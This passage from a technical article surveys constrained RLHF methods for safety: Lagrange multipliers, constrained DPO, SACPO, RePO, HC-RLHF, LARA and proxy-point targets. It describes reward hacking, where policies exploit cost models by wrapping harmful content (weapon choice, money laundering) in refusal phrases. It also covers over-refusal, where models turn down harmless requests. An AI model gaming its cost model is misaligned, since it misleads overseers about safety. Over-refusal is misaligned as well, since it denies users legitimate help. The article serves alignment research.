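For any given λ, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, r − λc. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) proves that the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for this sum at one particular λ. The proof relies on the same convexity that lets weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front, and requires that at least one policy stay strictly inside the limit. Both results concern ideal policies and hold only approximately for a real network.

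Any ideal policy found with the constraint could therefore also be found with a weighted sum. The constraint's advantage is that people specify a tolerable level of harm, and the weight is set during training.

In the dieting example, the sound advice P has a helpfulness of 1.0 and a cost of −1.0, and the dangerous advice Q has a helpfulness of 1.3 and a cost of +1.0. The reference policy chooses Q 5 percent of the time, and β is 0.1. If the policy chooses Q with probability q, its average cost is 2q − 1. Training on helpfulness alone would raise Q's share to 51 percent.

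| Limit on average cost | Largest permitted share of Q | Multiplier that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.003 |
| −0.9 | 5% | 0.15 |
| −0.98 | 1% | 0.23 |
| −0.998 | 0.1% | 0.35 |

Few people could guess that a multiplier of 0.23 means one dangerous answer in a hundred, and the right multiplier also depends on the other settings. Suppose the developer retrains the reward model and all helpfulness scores double. If the multiplier were fixed at 0.23, Q's share would rise from 1 percent to about 17 percent. If the limit were fixed at −0.98 instead, the multiplier would rise to 0.38 and Q's share would stay at 1 percent.

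The drawback is that the method is sensitive to a constant error in the cost model, which wouldn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses. With a limit of −0.9, if the cost model scores every response 0.5 too low, the policy appears safer than it is, so the multiplier falls from 0.15 to about 0.05 and Q's share rises from 5 to 30 percent.

### Choosing a limit that the policy can meet

No policy in the example can have an average cost below −1, because the safe response has the lowest cost, at −1. If the developer sets the limit at −1.1, every batch exceeds it and the multiplier never stops rising. The policy then trains almost entirely on reducing cost, and it becomes less helpful without ever meeting the limit.

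The logarithmic rule makes this failure sudden. With α = 0.04, a starting multiplier of 1 and a constant violation of 1 point, λ reaches 4.4 after 20 updates, 18 after 25 and more than 100,000 after 28. An implementation therefore needs an upper bound on λ. If λ stays at this bound, the limit may be infeasible.

A known safe policy gives a rough idea of where to put the bound. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, show that the best multiplier is at most

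(penalized reward of the best policy − penalized reward of the safe policy) / (margin by which the safe policy meets the limit)

where the penalized reward includes the KL penalty. For a limit of −0.9 in the example, always choosing P meets the limit with 0.1 to spare and loses about 0.02 of penalized reward. The multiplier therefore cannot exceed 0.20, and its actual value is 0.15. For a real model, the safe policy could be one that refuses every risky question. As the limit approaches the cost of that policy, the margin shrinks and the bound grows, because the last small reductions in harm can cost a great deal of helpfulness.

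The KL penalty also restricts which limits are possible. Dai and colleagues put half of it into the reward and half into the cost before dividing by 1 + λ. Working through their equations, the policy maximizes (r − λc)/(1 + λ) with a KL coefficient of β/2, whatever the multiplier. Even with an infinite λ, the ideal policy is then only the reference policy reweighted by exp(−2c/β). A limit below that policy's average cost is out of reach, so the developer would have to lower β or start from a safer model. (This leaves out an extra training term that keeps the policy close to its instruction-tuning data.)

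The units of the limit also need care. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. If the cost model fits the safety labels well, σ(c) is roughly the probability that a labeler would call a response harmful, so a response with a cost of −3 would have a probability of about 5 percent. An average cost of −3 doesn't mean that 5 percent of responses are harmful, though, because costs can vary widely around the average. They also trained a new cost model in each round, so −3 may not have meant the same thing both times. It is more dependable to have people label samples from several policies and measure the share of harmful responses at each average cost.

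### Evidence from three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and ran the whole procedure three times. Labelers judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent for the final model, Beaver-v3.

In side-by-side comparisons judged by people, Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 Elo points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and these gains correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31.

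The helpfulness result may overstate how helpful the method makes the model. The test prompts were largely chosen to provoke harmful answers, and Wachi and colleagues noticed in early experiments that GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful on such prompts than the researchers did. They therefore measured helpfulness on harmless questions in their own tests. They also say that models trained with Safe RLHF are frequently too cautious, giving harmless but unhelpful answers.

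The drop from 53.08 to 2.45 percent reflects the combined effect of everything that changed between rounds, including the multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers red-teamed the current model, attacking it with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the training data. Each round also used new labels and new reward and cost models. The policy started from the previous round's result, which also became its new reference policy, so the KL penalty no longer kept it near the original Alpaca. Researchers introduced the stricter limit of −3 at the same time as the red-teaming.

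A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. The researchers trained policies on r − νc with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare them with Alpaca. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

This result is hard to explain, because a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should lead to the same ideal policy. The best fixed weight may have been between those tested, since even a small change in weight can matter when the KL penalty is light. Alternatively, changing the weight during training may help the policy, for instance by reducing harm early and then letting helpfulness recover. The KL penalty may also have contributed, since dividing by 1 + λ changes its strength relative to the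 rewards. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The benefit of separate labels is also hard to isolate. Ordinary PPO on combined preferences, using responses from the first round, improved helpfulness considerably but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. The two methods used different labels and also balanced the objectives differently.

Dai and colleagues did not use a gold model to check whether the policy was exploiting errors in the cost model. They trained a "unified" reward model and cost model for quick evaluations, but used preference data from the same three rounds, so these models could share the errors of the ones used in training. The human judgments are better evidence, and make it unlikely that Beaver-v3's low costs were mostly due to errors in the cost model. However, they cover only the finished models, so they cannot show whether true harm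 rose at some point while the measured cost was falling.

One response from the first round looks like an exploit of the cost model. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 began and ended with a refusal but discussed suitable weapons in between. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless, but one would also expect them if refusal phrases lowered the cost regardless of what else the response contained. Red-teaming found these cases, and Beaver-v3 refused the same question without discussing which weapon to use.

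In principle, a limit should reduce the pressure to exploit the cost model. Once the policy meets the limit, the multiplier falls, whereas a large fixed weight would keep rewarding lower costs. The helpfulness reward has no limit, so the policy can still overoptimize it unless the developer caps that reward too.

### Enforcing the limit without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF is computationally demanding because the developer has to train a reward model and a cost model and keep both in memory during PPO. Several later methods replace PPO with DPO, but most of them lack the automatic search for the weight, which was the main benefit of the constraint.

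| Method | Models trained | How it sets the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, policy | Updates it throughout training |
| Constrained DPO | Reward model, cost model, policy | Runs DPO again for each new value |
| SACPO | Helpful policy, final policy | By hand, or by averaging two models |
| Primal-dual DPO | Helpful policy, final policy | By hand in the main version |
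| SafeDPO | Policy | Has no multiplier |

Constrained DPO, from Liu and colleagues, stays closest to the original. It scores the responses in an existing dataset with the reward and cost models, computes r − λc for each, and uses these values in the Bradley-Terry model to sample new preference labels. After running DPO on the relabeled pairs, it measures the policy's average cost, adjusts λ and repeats. Raising λ from 0 to 1 would reduce how often the dangerous diet advice Q wins its comparisons with P from 57 percent to 15 percent. The method fits on a single 40-gigabyte GPU, but every new value of λ requires another DPO run.

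Liu and colleagues tested this approach on Llama-2-7B, scoring responses with a reward model and a cost model. Higher reward and lower cost are better, and the cost limit was 0.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
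| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

The policy with λ = 0.4 had an average cost just under the limit and got the highest reward of the three that met it. Beaver-v1 was far below the limit of 0 used in its training, so it may have sacrificed more helpfulness than necessary. However, the comparison is not quite fair because Beaver-v1 started from the older LLaMA model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says constrained DPO provides explicit safety guarantees, but any such guarantee covers only the average cost and depends on an accurate cost model. With λ = 0.4, the costs of individual responses had an average of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, so the policy probably still produced many harmful responses.

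SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. It relies on the fact that the ideal policy for r − λc is proportional to

π_h(y | x) · exp(−λ c(x, y) / β)

where π_h is the ideal policy for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore run DPO on helpfulness pairs first, then treat the result as the reference policy and run DPO on safety pairs with a KL coefficient of β/λ. The two steps can use different datasets and even different algorithms.

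The developer has to supply the multiplier λ, though, and the worst-case loss in the theory grows exponentially with the error in λ. Wachi and colleagues decided against updating λ during training because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and repeated training is slow. They suggest training one cautious policy with a deliberately high λ and averaging its weights with those of the helpful policy. They used β = 0.1 and λ = 10 for the cautious policy. If averaging weights roughly averages log probabilities, giving the cautious policy a 25, 50 or 75 percent share of the average corresponds to a λ of about 2.5, 5 or 7.5.

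In tests with Alpaca-7B, SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4 on 129 harmless prompts and 83 red-teaming prompts. In theory, the order of the helpfulness and safety steps should not matter, but it sometimes affected the results. Results were much worse when DPO was replaced in the safety step with an algorithm that learns from single responses labeled good or bad.

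*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) also begins by training a helpful policy with DPO. It then trains the final policy on harm comparisons, using the helpful policy to infer how much more helpful one response is than another. The paper derives its loss differently from SACPO's, but the original reference policy cancels out, leaving the same loss as SACPO's safety step. Its main addition to SACPO is a method for finding λ. After each DPO run, people judge several times whether each response in a sample is safe, and the log odds of "unsafe" estimate that response's cost. If 2 out of 10 judgments are "unsafe", the cost is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.4. The method then uses the average cost to update λ by the simple additive rule, with an upper bound.

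Du and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the violation of the limit shrink toward zero with enough training rounds, judgments and preference data, provided the data cover the relevant responses. Their experiments depart from this procedure because human feedback during training is expensive. The main version uses a fixed multiplier of 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adaptive version starts from the policy trained with a multiplier of 2 and updates λ using a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. This improved the results considerably with less than an hour of extra training, but it requires a cost model, which the method was designed to avoid.

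SafeDPO, a 2025 method from Kim and colleagues, simplifies training the most, because the developer trains only one model and doesn't have to choose a multiplier. According to *Suan* (2026), it uses ordinary preference pairs with each response labeled as safe or unsafe. *BSO* (2026) explains that SafeDPO reverses the preference if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs DPO with an added margin for pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic.

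In effect, SafeDPO replaces the limit with a rule that ranks every safe response above every unsafe one, however unhelpful the safe one is. The developer can no longer specify a tolerable level of harm. The swap also leaves pairs of unsafe responses unchanged, so if these pairs stay in the data, the policy still learns from them to prefer the more helpful response.

Du and colleagues compared most of these methods using 7-billion-parameter models. On the test set from the Safe RLHF project, primal-dual DPO did significantly better than SafeDPO and better than SACPO, but worse than Beaver-v3. SACPO's safety step uses the same loss as primal-dual DPO, so its lower score must come from other differences, such as the multiplier or the training settings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, primal-dual DPO did best. These scores came from the reward and cost models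 from the first round of Safe RLHF, so the comparison could miss any flaw that those models don't penalize.

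## Harm that a limit on the average lets through

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give dangerous answers. Suppose 95 out of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other 5 have a cost of +10. The average is −0.45, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though 5 percent of its responses are badly harmful.

Lowering the limit does not necessarily help. If the policy made the five harmful responses as safe as the others, the average would fall to −1. If it left them alone and made the other 95 more guarded, lowering their cost to −2 each, the average would fall further, to −1.4. Very safe refusals can therefore offset harmful answers in the average.

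Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

The next table applies the average limit and three alternatives, explained below, to the same 100 responses.

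| Quantity that must not exceed 0 | Value | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | −0.45 | Yes |
| Average cost, counting safe responses as 0 (RePO) | 0.50 | No |
| Amount by which the average exceeds 0 (CS-RLHF) | 0 | Yes |
| Upper 90 percent confidence bound on the average (HC-RLHF) | −0.14 | Yes |

### Penalizing every harmful response

Rectified policy optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, aims to keep the cost of every response at or below 0. It replaces each cost c with max(c, 0) in the training objective:

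maximize E[r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Under Safe RLHF's ordinary multiplier, the policy gains as much from lowering a safe response's cost from −1 to −10 as from lowering a harmful response's cost from +10 to +1. RePO removes the gain from making a safe response safer.

RePO trains on helpfulness alone for the safe responses in each batch, and on a weighted combination of helpfulness and cost for the harmful ones. It then raises λ in proportion to the batch's average of max(c, 0), up to a fixed maximum. Because this average can't be negative, λ never falls.

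Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a limit on every response. The equivalence holds only if the penalty can grow without bound, but λ is capped in training. A language model also gives almost any response at least a tiny probability, so it can only come close to meeting such a limit.

The table shows their results for two small models. The costs and the share of responses within the limit come from the cost model used in RePO's training. GPT-4 judged safety on a different set of prompts.

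| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
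| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 points below the limit, but 23 percent of its responses still exceeded the limit. RePO had the highest share of safe responses for both models, and GPT-4's evaluations gave the same ranking.

RePO also had the lowest average cost, so some of its advantage may come from penalizing harm more strongly overall. A better test would compare it with a Safe RLHF policy trained to the same average cost. The Alpaca-7B comparison also used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other groups had trained with their own settings and released.

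### Firmer limits on the average

CS-RLHF uses a similar penalty, but applies it to the average cost. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give the objective, apart from the KL penalty, as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(E[c(x, y)] − limit, 0)

In the example, the average cost is below the limit, so the penalty is zero and does not discourage the five harmful responses. Pandit and colleagues chose the average because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle.

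The weight λ is fixed, but unlike a fixed weight in an ordinary weighted sum, it stops rewarding lower costs once the average meets the limit, so a developer can set it high without making the policy needlessly cautious. For rewards between −R and R, Pandit and colleagues state that the ideal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, because the ideal policy never incurs a penalty larger than the reward it gains by breaking the limit. That gain can be as large as 2R, though, so λ should be at least 2R/ε. For example, if the largest possible gain is 10 points and the tolerance is 0.1, λ has to be at least 100. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial and did not calculate R, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policies they trained stay within a given tolerance of the limit.

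The cost model limits compensation more than the penalty does. It is a classifier whose output lies between 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, so a refusal can never receive a large negative cost. With a perfect classifier, the average cost in the example would be 0.05, the share of harmful responses, which would exceed a limit of 0.01. But a classifier's output indicates little about how harmful a response is, which is why Dai and colleagues had rejected using one.

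Human judges compared responses from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. They also found it more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show which change helped.

HC-RLHF addresses sampling error: a policy may meet the limit on the responses sampled during training but exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, first train under a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then test the policy on held-out prompts by calculating

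average cost + t · s / √m

where m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If this bound is above the limit, HC-RLHF returns no policy at all. The developer chooses the maximum probability δ of getting a policy whose true average exceeds the limit.

In the example, s is 2.41 and t is 1.29 for 90 percent confidence, so the bound is −0.45 + 0.31 = −0.14 and the policy passes. With 10,000 responses in the same proportions, the bound would be −0.42. More data makes the developer more certain of the average, but 5 percent of the responses are still harmful. The standard deviation in the training limit discourages extreme costs, but it increases with unusually safe refusals as well as harmful answers.

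HC-RLHF's cost model also lacks a meaningful zero. Chittepu and colleagues trained it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The test can therefore show with high confidence that the average cost is below 0, but a cost below 0 does not necessarily mean that a response is safe. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

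In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. This is only just enough evidence that its failure rate is below 10 percent, since a method that failed 10 percent of the time would have a 4 percent chance of passing all 30. In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested, from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

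### Comparing whole distributions

A constraint can cover the tail of the cost distribution, where the rare responses with very high costs fall. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes RAD, another 2026 method, as doing this by requiring one distribution of costs to dominate another. In the simplest form of dominance, the share of the policy's responses above any given cost level may not exceed the share in the comparison distribution.

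Suppose the comparison distribution has 97 responses with a cost of 0 and 3 with a cost of +10. Its average cost is 0.3, so the policy in the example has the better average. The policy still fails because it has five responses with a cost of +10, while the comparison distribution has three.

RAD enforces dominance with optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions. When costs are single numbers, this means sorting both sets and pairing them in order. Here the fourth and fifth most harmful responses each have a cost of +10, while the responses paired with them have a cost of 0. But the protection is relative to the comparison distribution, so a policy with five responses at +10 would pass if that distribution had six.

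### Why the final policy can miss the limit

Training against a limit can also oscillate. The multiplier on harm keeps rising while the policy's average harm is above the limit. By the time the average falls to the limit, the multiplier is too high, so the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls, and it is too low by the time the average rises back to the limit.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example in which gradient steps change x to increase x · y and change y to decrease it. The balance point is (0, 0), but each round, in which both variables take a step of size α, multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.5, the distance roughly triples in ten rounds.

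They also ran a small example closer to language model training. One response has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and the policy may choose the first at most 30 percent of the time. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that already chooses the first response 30 percent of the time, the correct multiplier is 1. The ideal policy would choose that response 76 percent of the time with a multiplier of 0.9 and only 5 percent with 1.1. Ordinary alternating updates oscillated without settling.

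Classical guarantees for such updates cover the average of the policies produced during training. If the policy alternates between choosing the restricted response 55 percent and 5 percent of the time, the average is 30 percent, which meets the limit. However, developers normally deploy the final policy, which may be the one at 55 percent. They could save every policy and pick one at random for each prompt, but half the answers would then come from a policy that breaks the limit.

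In each round, the optimistic primal-dual method of Li and colleagues takes a provisional step for the policy and the multiplier, then uses the result to correct the actual step. Their language model experiment used a simpler version, which replaces the latest violation gₜ in the multiplier's update with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. If the violation falls from 2 to 1, the corrected value is 0, so the multiplier stops rising before the policy reaches the limit.

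The final policy and multiplier provably converge to the best ones, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof requires exact optimization over all possible policies, bounded rewards, and at least one policy strictly inside the limit. With a neural network, the policy is guaranteed to converge only to a region around the best solution, and the size of that region depends on the errors in each update. The limit applies to the average cost, so even a policy that converges exactly can write five harmful responses in every hundred.

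Li and colleagues tested the optimistic method on Alpaca-7B with a step size of 0.5 for the logarithm of the multiplier, where Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 to 0.04. They chose large steps to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic method met the limit, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety scores, but the experiment doesn't show whether the optimistic method helps at normal step sizes.

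### Finding the multiplier without training the policy

A developer who can calculate the multiplier directly avoids oscillation. For any λ, the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β), and its average cost never rises as λ increases. The developer can therefore find the right λ by repeatedly halving a search interval.

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), from Chittepu and colleagues, does this with a small set of calibration prompts. It samples several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them, and searches for the λ at which the reweighted average cost equals the limit. In the dieting example with a limit of −0.98, it would find the multiplier of 0.23 without any training. Best-of-n then samples from the unchanged language model and picks the response with the highest r − λc.

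LARA's guarantee covers the sampling error in λ, but the limit still applies only to the average. Best-of-n matches the ideal policy only roughly because the strength of selection depends on n instead of β. LARA can also steer generation token by token, but the LARA paper describes the multiplier as a heuristic in that setting.

On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-n with LARA's multiplier scored higher than SafeDPO on helpfulness and about the same on harmlessness under separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between the two. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, the scores for best-of-n hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The LARA paper attributes this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the judge's scores would also hardly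 change if a higher multiplier lowered the measured cost without making the responses safer.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) applies a similar search to a fixed set of preferences from several sources. It maximizes the average reward of one source while keeping the other's average above a minimum. The sources could be the general population and a protected group, or separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The paper states that the guarantee does not extend to single prompts or responses.

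Their conservative version is the only method here whose guarantee covers some of the error in a learned reward or cost. It raises the minimum by an upper bound on the estimation error. If the minimum is 0 and every estimated reward is accurate to within 0.2, the policy's estimated average must be at least 0.2, which ensures that its true average is at least 0. If the method can't find a policy that meets the raised minimum, it returns none.

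The error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as much data. The bound depends on the assumptions that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the assumed form of the reward is wrong, more data may not remove the error.

Latham and Moharrami's main experiment selected one of two existing responses to each prompt, maximizing safety while requiring average helpfulness of at least −0.647. Estimated helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648 on the training data, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The experiment did not use the conservative version, and it used the same estimated rewards to select the responses and to score them.

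### When the cost model is wrong

A policy can satisfy all of these limits by exploiting a faulty cost model. Suppose the cost model gives −3 to any response that opens with a refusal, even if dangerous instructions follow. A policy that always answers this way has an average cost of −3 and no response above 0, so RePO's penalty is zero and the upper bound in HC-RLHF is also −3. Under Safe RLHF, the multiplier falls because the policy is well inside the limit, so the helpfulness reward has more influence and can favor the dangerous instructions.

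Pandit and colleagues give an example of such an answer from Safe RLHF. It describes money laundering as highly illegal and not recommended, then explains how to do it by moving money through a series of accounts.

Human reviewers checked 1,000 responses from CS-RLHF. Its cost model had passed 898 of them, but the reviewers judged 56 of those (6.2 percent) unsafe. These may be ordinary classification errors rather than exploits learned in training. The same cost model passed 786 responses from Safe RLHF, which was not trained against it, and the reviewers judged 9.2 percent of those unsafe. If CS-RLHF had learned to exploit its cost model, its rate would probably be higher than Safe RLHF's, although the two policies may also differ in how often they write unsafe responses.

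A developer could make the cost estimate more conservative with an ensemble. High costs are bad, so WCO would use the highest cost given by any model, and UWO would add a multiple of the variance to the mean instead of subtracting it.

The ensemble's costs should be combined for each response before they are averaged across responses. Suppose that, in the example with 100 responses, each of five cost models detects a different one of the harmful responses and gives the other 99 a cost of −1. Each model's average cost is then −0.89, so the highest of the five averages is also −0.89. Taking the highest cost for each response first identifies all five harmful ones, and RePO's penalty would then apply to them.

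The experiments with RePO, CS-RLHF, HC-RLHF and LARA each used a single cost model to enforce the limit, so they do not test this idea. As with reward ensembles, using several cost models would not help against an error they all share, such as giving a low cost to any response that opens with a refusal.

### Over-refusal

The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a policy turns down harmless requests. Conservative estimates can make over-refusal worse, because the highest of several noisy cost estimates is usually above the true cost. If that estimate is 1.16 points too high, a harmless response with a true cost of −1 gets an estimated cost of +0.16, which exceeds a limit of 0.

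A cost model that reacts to alarming words has a similar effect. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says to call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless response unsafe. The same cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF safe, although people judged at least 714 of them safe.

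Pandit and colleagues partly blame the ranking loss, because k responses produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. However, Safe RLHF's loss includes the safety labels of both responses in every comparison, so the labels' influence grows with the rankings' influence. Their other explanation, sensitivity to keywords, fits the lock-picking example better.

Another comparison used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words as well as harmful requests. Human judges found that CS-RLHF correctly refused more harmful requests than Safe RLHF (191 compared with 179) and correctly answered more harmless prompts (225 compared with 221).

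Average helpfulness can hide over-refusal, as average cost hides harm, because detailed answers to some questions can offset refusals of others. For example, RePO's gain of 1.01 points in average helpfulness on Alpaca-7B doesn't show how many harmless requests the trained model refused. To prevent over-refusal, a developer can set a separate limit on the share of harmless prompts that the policy refuses.

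## Stopping each reward at the point where it ceases to track quality

A limit on harm does not prevent the policy from overoptimizing helpfulness, because the helpfulness reward can keep rising after it stops tracking quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) uses constraints to counter overoptimization itself. Its method gives each reward a target and trains the policy to reach but not exceed it.

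The target for each reward is its proxy point, the score beyond which higher scores no longer mean better quality. A developer can find it by training a policy on that reward alone without a KL penalty, measuring quality independently at regular intervals, and plotting quality against the reward to see the score at which quality peaks.

### The task and the quality measure

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. They used two rewards, both based on comparing the model's line with the one in the original conversation. The first, METEOR, is a score for matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The second, the intent reward, is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

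The quality measure averaged three other measures of word overlap and three measures of diversity, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these six so that the average would rise and then fall under both rewards, and they say it does not model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether constraints prevent a known decline, but it cannot show how often such declines occur.

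### Proxy points of combined rewards

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* trained five policies on each reward separately, then plotted quality against both scores and fitted a smooth surface to the points. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate proxy points. This peak is a prediction from the surface, and no run had reached it. The main experiments used targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

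Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. For example, let d and w be a policy's average scores for detail and warmth, and suppose that quality is d + w − d² − w², which is highest when both scores are 0.5. If training on detail alone also raises warmth by half as much, quality during that run is 1.5d − 1.25d². This peaks at d = 0.6, so the proxy point for detail is 0.6. Training on warmth alone gives the same result. Setting both targets at 0.6 overshoots, but only lowers quality from 0.50 to 0.48. The error is larger if training on one reward lowers the other by half as much. Both proxy points are then 0.2, and using them as targets gives a quality of only 0.32.

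Proxy points can also shift when rewards are uncorrelated. Suppose that detail (d) and warmth (w) both make answers longer, and quality is d + w − (d + w)². If training on one leaves the other at 0, each has a proxy point of 0.5, but quality falls to 0 when both scores reach 0.5. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface for only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation. Their result shows that proxy points found separately can be wrong for a combination, but it does not show how much of the error comes from correlation.

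Adding a reward to correct another reward's flaw can therefore move existing proxy points as well as introduce a new one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, similarly warns that every component added to shape a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Holding each reward at its target

The version that performed best, called ξ-PPO, solves this problem:

maximize −KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[rᵢ] = θᵢ for every reward i

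Here θᵢ is the target for reward i. The policy should reach useful scores while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. Moskovitz and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary PPO and three other variants.

| Method | What the policy maximizes | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness to the targets, with fixed weights | None |
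| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | At least the target |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL | At most the target |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Exactly the target |

As with a limit on harm, each condition gets a Lagrange multiplier, here written ξᵢ:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ ξᵢ · (E[rᵢ] − θᵢ)

new ξᵢ = ξᵢ + step · (θᵢ − E[rᵢ])

While the multipliers stay fixed, this is ordinary training on a weighted sum, with ξᵢ as the weight on reward i. Each multiplier update raises the weight on any reward below its target and lowers the weight on any reward above it.

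μ-PPO does not allow negative weights. It can stop encouraging a reward that has passed its target, but it cannot push the score back down, and training on the other rewards may carry it further up. An exact target may require a negative weight.

For example, suppose scores for helpfulness and detail under the reference policy are normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. With weights a on helpfulness and b on detail, the ideal policy has an average helpfulness of a + 0.5b and an average detail of 0.5a + b. The targets are 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for detail, and the step size is 1. The policy adapts fully to the new weights after each update.

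| Update | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on detail | Helpfulness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | −0.25 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.13 | −0.38 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Final values | 1.20 | −0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The first update raises detail well above its target, so the second makes the weight on detail negative. The weight has to stay negative because training on helpfulness alone would bring detail to 0.5. Under μ-PPO, the weight would settle at 0, leaving detail at 0.5. Lowering detail from 0.5 to 0.2 increases the KL divergence from 0.50 to 0.56.

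A negative weight is also risky because it rewards any response with a lower detail score, including one that leaves out something the user needs.

### Keeping the weights stable

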